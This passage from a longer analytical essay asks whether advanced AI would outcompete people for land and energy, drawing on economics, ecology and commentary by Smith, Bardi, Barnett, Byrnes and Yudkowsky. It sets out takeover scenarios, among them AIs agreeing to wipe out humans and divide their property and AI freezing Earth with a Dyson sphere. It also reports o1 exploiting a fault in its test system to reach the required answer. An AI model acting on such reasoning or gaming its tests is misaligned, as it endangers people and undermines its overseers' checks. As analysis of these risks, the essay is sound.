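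Smith replies that demand grows too, because a society with more AI is richer and spends more. This raises the value of AI's best uses, and therefore the opportunity cost of using it for anything else. He concludes that comparative advantage still matters however abundant AI becomes.

### What if more energy means more computing?

Comparative advantage never disappears, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose that owners can add computing whenever a unit earns more than it costs to make. They will keep adding it until the last unit only just covers its cost, and by then there is enough for medicine as well as engineering. An AI appointment is worth five of the doctor's, so patients won't pay the doctor more than a fifth of what the AI costs:

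| Cost of a unit of computing | Most the doctor can charge for an hour |
|---|---|
| $2,000 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 |
| $5 | $1 |

At $2,000, the doctor can charge the full value of the appointment, as in Smith's example, but at $5 the doctor can't live on the pay, despite still having a comparative advantage in medicine. Mohseni cites economic models in which wages likewise fall to the cost of the computing that replaces human work once machines can do every task.

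Smith accepts a version of this limit. People need energy, though not computing. If owners could make more computing just by using more energy, he writes, they might profit from letting people starve. He compares this to the fate of horses. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but the city land their stables occupied and the time people spent looking after them became more valuable in other uses. A wage low enough to keep horses in work would not have covered their feed.

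Smith doubts that computing will ever be so easy to make. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so he infers that something other than energy must be limiting production. This is good evidence about the present but weaker evidence about a future in which AI and robots can build the factories, because they could also supply the skilled labour and specialised machinery that are scarce now. He also mentions a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages collapse suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last human task.

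Comparative advantage also shows only that trade can be better than no trade, but a stronger party may be able to take what it wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) illustrates this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* with two countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Trade reduces the more productive country's work from 26 hours to 25, and the other's from 50 to 45. But if the more productive country were also stronger and could save two hours by seizing the other's fields, it would do better to seize them. Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, points to the European settlement of the Americas, where the labour of Native Americans was not necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land Native Americans lived on.

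### Who could pay more for the field that feeds one person?

Current prices roughly indicate how well growing food for people would compete for land with generating electricity for machines. American farmers were on course to harvest 53.3 bushels of wheat an acre in the 2025/26 season, or about 0.36 kilograms per square metre, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2025). At 3,400 kilocalories per kilogram, that yield averages 0.16 watts of food energy per square metre over a year. A person uses about 100 watts, or just over 2,000 kilocalories a day, so someone who ate only wheat would need 625 square metres, a plot 25 metres on each side.

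The land requirements in *Solar Land Supply Constraints for Data Centers* imply that a solar farm supplies 15 to 22 watts of electricity per square metre, averaged over day and night. Even at a more cautious 10 watts, it produces about 60 times as much energy as wheat from the same area. ACP (2026), a clean-energy industry group, puts solar power's advantage over maize grown for fuel at 30 to 100 times.

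To compare what the two crops earn, take the wheat price of $6.20 a bushel that USDA Economic Research Service's *Wheat Outlook* (2026) forecasts for 2026/27. For electricity, take the $61.40 per megawatt-hour that North American buyers were agreeing to pay for solar power in mid-2026, as reported in TaiyangNews' *Europe Solar PPA Prices Rise In Q2 2026 As US Market Softens* (2026). Cropland rents for an average of $160 an acre in the United States and $261 in Illinois, according to Farm Policy News' *US Cropland Tops $6,000 per Acre for First Time in 2026* (2026). In AgriNews' *Farm managers surveyed on renewable energy agreements* (2026), most Illinois farm managers who gave a figure said that wind and solar developers were offering $1,000 to $1,999 an acre, and none had seen an offer below $1,000. For the plot that feeds one person, these figures become:

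| | Wheat | Solar farm |
|---|---|---|
| Average output | 100 watts of food | 6,250 watts of electricity |
| Value of a year's output | $51 | $3,360 |
| Yearly rent | $25 (US average) or $40 (Illinois) | $154 to $309 (Illinois) |

The rents are a better guide than the value of the output, because solar panels cost much more than seed. Berkeley Lab (2025) estimated that electricity from large American solar farms cost $60 per megawatt-hour to produce in 2024 before tax credits, which would use up almost all of the $3,360. Even so, the lowest solar rent is three times the value of all the wheat the plot can grow.

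Demand from AI could widen the gap. If a data centre paid one cent more per kilowatt-hour, the plot would earn another $550 a year, more than ten times the value of the wheat. Solar developers would keep most of this extra income while they had plenty of other land to choose from, but if land ran short, they could use it to outbid farmers.

People can also bid more for farmland than they do now, because they would pay more for wheat if it were scarce. If farmers had to pay $1,000 an acre in rent instead of $160 and passed on the whole difference, wheat would cost about $22 a bushel, and one person's supply for a year would cost about $180, or 50 cents a day. Most Americans could easily afford that, but it would be a heavy burden for someone living on $2 a day and impossible for someone with no income. How much people can bid for farmland therefore depends on their wages. A worker whom comparative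 advantage keeps employed at $1 an hour could still buy bread at today's solar rents, but not if AI made electricity valuable enough to raise those rents twentyfold.

### Owners, laws and empty deserts

The calculation assumes that everyone has to bid for land, but some people already own it. At the average US cropland price of $6,020 an acre, the plot would cost about $930. Its owner could lease it to a solar developer for $154, buy $51 worth of wheat and keep the rest. Growing demand from AI would make that owner richer but raise the price of bread for a neighbour who owned nothing. Moravec's warning about prices "beyond human reach" therefore applies mainly to people without property, at least while the law protects property owners.

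Governments can also keep land from simply going to the highest bidder. They can reserve fields for food, tax the electricity that data centres use or give people money to buy bread. But they can also favour energy over food. American law requires fuel companies to use biofuels, and ACP estimates that farmers grow maize for ethanol on about 40 million acres. At the wheat yield above, that area could supply the food energy for roughly 260 million people. ACP argues that solar farms occupy too little farmland to affect the US food supply significantly. The group has a stake in the matter, but the much larger area used for ethanol supports its point.

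Solar farms don't need fertile soil either, so they could be built without taking cropland. At 10 watts per square metre, they could supply the 950 terawatt-hours that data centres may use in 2030 from about 11,000 square kilometres, or roughly 0.1% of the Sahara.

Developers still want farmland. In the survey reported by AgriNews, developers or brokers had approached 26% of farm managers about land for a data centre in the first half of 2026, and 48% of managers had a farm enter a new wind or solar agreement. Illinois has less sun than the Sahara, but it has flat land, roads, power lines and customers. Developers will choose empty desert over farmland only if building there costs less, including the cost of providing what the desert lacks.

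### Would machines prefer to live elsewhere?

Some writers expect machines to move much further away. *Scientific American*'s *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI’s Future* (2023) points out that machines don't need oxygen or food from living things, and raises the hope that people might persuade them to mine the outer planets and leave Earth alone. It also notes that new ways of life need not eliminate old ones. Bacteria survived the evolution of animals and plants, and some gained a new home in animals' guts.

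However, advanced AI may have little reason to preserve resources it doesn't need. More than two billion years ago, bacteria that lived on sunlight released oxygen into the air as a waste product. The oxygen was poisonous to many of the microbes already living on Earth, and their descendants survive mainly in places it doesn't reach, such as deep mud. Machines that don't need breathable air or a mild climate could likewise ruin both without competing with humans for them.

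Ugo Bardi's *The Limits to AIs* (2026), an essay he wrote with the AI model Claude, gives the most detailed picture of separation. Trees usually outcompete grass for light, but they can't grow above a certain altitude, and grass grows there without them. Bardi expects a similar boundary between people and AI. Solar panels do best in deserts, where few people live. They do worse in monsoon regions, at high latitudes and in rainforests, where cloud removes 40% to 60% of the sunlight. He estimates that 30% to 40% of the world's ice-free land suits people reasonably well but solar panels badly.

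Bardi thinks AI would then leave for space because more energy is available there. A panel near Earth but outside the atmosphere receives 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre all the time, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. He acknowledges that machines in space would have to get rid of waste heat and protect their circuits from radiation, but regards both problems as solvable.

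His treeline is a weaker barrier than a real one, because a tree above the treeline can't keep itself alive, while a solar panel under cloud still works. If cloud halved a solar farm's output from 10 watts per square metre to 5, the farm would still produce about 30 times as much energy as a wheat field of the same size. Poor sunshine is therefore a reason AI might settle in cloudy regions last, but it doesn't explain why AI would never settle there.

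Even in Bardi's account, AI displaces people from much of what they use now, though they avoid extinction. AI keeps some land near the equator and mines what remains of Earth's minerals. People live on the temperate and polar land, recycle metal from the ruins of the present civilisation, and end up fewer in number and with simpler technology. Bardi expects advanced AI to be merciful, but he calls this part of the essay highly speculative.

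### Would AI have any reason to harm people it didn't need?

An AI that had stopped depending on people might have no reason to fight them. Matthew Barnett (2024), defending his essay *Consider granting AIs freedom*, argued that as people become weaker relative to AI, harming them becomes easier but also less important. He compared such people to hunter-gatherers, who almost never stand in the way of what modern city-dwellers want. If hunter-gatherers ran the world's governments, though, their opponents would have a reason to fight them.

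Barnett recognises that people harm wild animals without having anything against them, as loggers did when they cut down the ivory-billed woodpecker's forests. He gives three reasons to expect AI to treat people better. Unlike animals, people can negotiate, trade and make agreements. AIs may adopt a norm against harming less capable beings, since any of them could one day be in that position. And people might improve their own abilities with technology, for instance by copying their minds onto computers.

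Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Barnett that such norms are stable among people because almost everyone cares about following them. He argued that AIs without that motive would respect a norm only while someone had the power to enforce it. If none of them cared about people, they could all gain by agreeing to wipe people out and divide up human property. Barnett answered that AI would create so much new wealth that people would probably still be better off than if AI had never existed, though he admitted he had not fully defended this view.

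Hunter-gatherers are also a less comforting comparison than Barnett suggests. Farmers took most of the land that suited farming, including land where hunter-gatherers had lived. Many of the hunter-gatherers who kept their way of life into the twentieth century lived in places where crops grow badly or not at all, such as the Kalahari Desert and the Arctic. Hunter-gatherers lost their best land even though they posed no threat to anyone's goals. Barnett's argument removes one motive for harming people, the wish to defeat an opponent, but not the demand for land and energy.

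### Does it matter that Earth is a tiny part of the solar system?

Earth receives only about 0.00000005% of the sunlight that leaves the Sun, so an AI that could use the rest would seem to have little reason to bother with Earth. Yudkowsky replies that an AI may not give up even this small share if it doesn't care about sparing Earth. He compares the sunlight to the fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French businessman. If Arnault has $170 billion, the same share of it is about $77. Arnault can easily afford to give a particular stranger $77, but that doesn't mean he will.

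The danger in Yudkowsky's essay comes from a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors built around the Sun. To let sunlight reach Earth, an AI that built one would have to leave a gap and lose a little energy. *But why would the AI kill us?* similarly warns that enclosing the Sun would freeze everything living on Earth, even if the AI never touched it. Yudkowsky compares offering to pay the AI for sunlight to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault would have to value the biscuit at $77 or more and be unable to buy one for less elsewhere.

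He also calculates that 800 gigawatts would be enough to run every living human body, at 100 watts each, but this counts only the energy in the food. Growing that food as wheat would take 625 square metres per person, or 5 million square kilometres for 8 billion people, and a climate in which wheat can grow. Supporting everyone would therefore take a tiny share of a star's energy but a substantial amount of Earth's land.

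The argument refutes the claim that the size of the solar system is enough to protect people. It does not show that AI would refuse to spare Earth, because doing so would take such a small share of its resources that a very slight wish to keep people alive would be enough. A reader commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?* estimated that killing people would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Partly for that reason, the reader put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50% rather than 99%. The reader also warned that an AI developing as fast as it could might wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a side effect.

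### Where do settlers go when the best places are full?

At the end of the 1960s, Stephen Fretwell and Henry Lucas worked out how birds would spread across a landscape if each settled wherever it would do best. The first arrivals take the best habitat. As it fills, each bird there does less well, until a newcomer would do equally well in the empty second-best habitat. Both then fill together, and later arrivals spread to the third-best. When the biologist John Krebs removed great tits from an oak wood near Oxford, others moved in from the surrounding hedgerows, where great tits bred less successfully.

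Bardi's argument requires AI to prefer space to deserts, and deserts to farmland. Today the order is nearly the reverse, because launching equipment is expensive and sites near power lines are convenient. But suppose that he is right about the future. In an invented example, the first unit of AI equipment earns a return of 12 in space, 9 in the desert and 7 on farmland. Each extra unit lowers the return by 0.1 in space, which has plenty of room, and by 1 in the other two places. Fretwell and Lucas's rule then gives:

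| Total AI equipment | In space | In deserts | On farmland | Return on the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 52 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 88 | 80 | 5 | 3 | 4 |

AI uses no farmland until its total equipment reaches 52 units, so at first it appears to occupy a separate niche. Beyond that point, it starts to spread onto the fields. If the farmland has room for only three units, the last field is gone when the total reaches 88, even though more than nine-tenths of the equipment is in space. AI's initial preference for other locations therefore doesn't show that it will stay off farmland as it grows.

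The same reasoning applies to deserts. The International Energy Agency expects data centres' electricity use to double between 2025 and 2030. If it kept doubling every five years, solar farms supplying it would fill the Sahara about 50 years after 2030. Other limits would probably slow the growth long before then, but the calculation shows how quickly even a large refuge would fill if demand for it kept doubling.

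People and AI would stay separate only if something made people's land not worth taking or kept AI's demand from growing to include it. The treeline is an example of the first condition. Trees don't spread above it, however crowded the forest below becomes, because a tree there would lose more than it gained.

A high enough cost could do this. In the example, a tax of 2 on each unit of equipment on farmland would raise the total at which the first field is lost from 52 to 74. A tax of 7 would keep AI off the fields because it would leave no return. Resistance or pollution charges would work in the same way. But if better technology doubled every return, the first unit on farmland would earn 14 and a tax of 7 would no longer be enough, so the cost has to rise with what AI can earn.

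A limit on demand would be safer, because it wouldn't need to keep pace with technology. In the example, an AI population that wanted no more than 50 units would never reach the fields. This is realistic only if AI's goals can be satisfied.

Yudkowsky doubts that they will be, because developers compete to build AI that keeps working at hard problems. If one of OpenAI's systems escaped to the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would count it as a failure and build another. He also describes a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a computer program that had failed to start. The model found a fault in the testing system, used it to start the program, and got the answer it had been told to find. This is good evidence that training can produce persistence, but weaker evidence of unlimited demand, since a system can work hard to finish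 a task and seek nothing more once it has finished.

A rule could protect the fields whatever AI wanted, if someone enforced it. Fretwell and Lucas considered territorial birds, whose residents can keep newcomers out of the best habitat even when the newcomers would do better there. People are the residents in this comparison, and they still control the world's governments. When Smith republished his essay in 2026, he described it as a case for some legal limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the energy and land people need. But a resident bird keeps its territory only while it can win the fight, and a legal limit would fail if AI became powerful enough to ignore it.

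If AI preferred to leave people their land, it would do so even if no one forced it to. But competition could eliminate that preference, as in Mohseni's example of caring and uncaring AIs.

The strength of this pressure depends on how much restraint slows growth. If AI lineages had already spread around the Sun and grew in proportion to the energy they collected, one that spared Earth its sunlight would grow more slowly than its rivals by about one part in two billion. A rival that started out equal would need about 1.5 billion rounds of growth to become twice as large. Restraint would slow growth far more while AI was still mainly on Earth, building its first rockets and collectors with the same land, metal and electricity that people use. A preference for sparing people would have to survive that period first.
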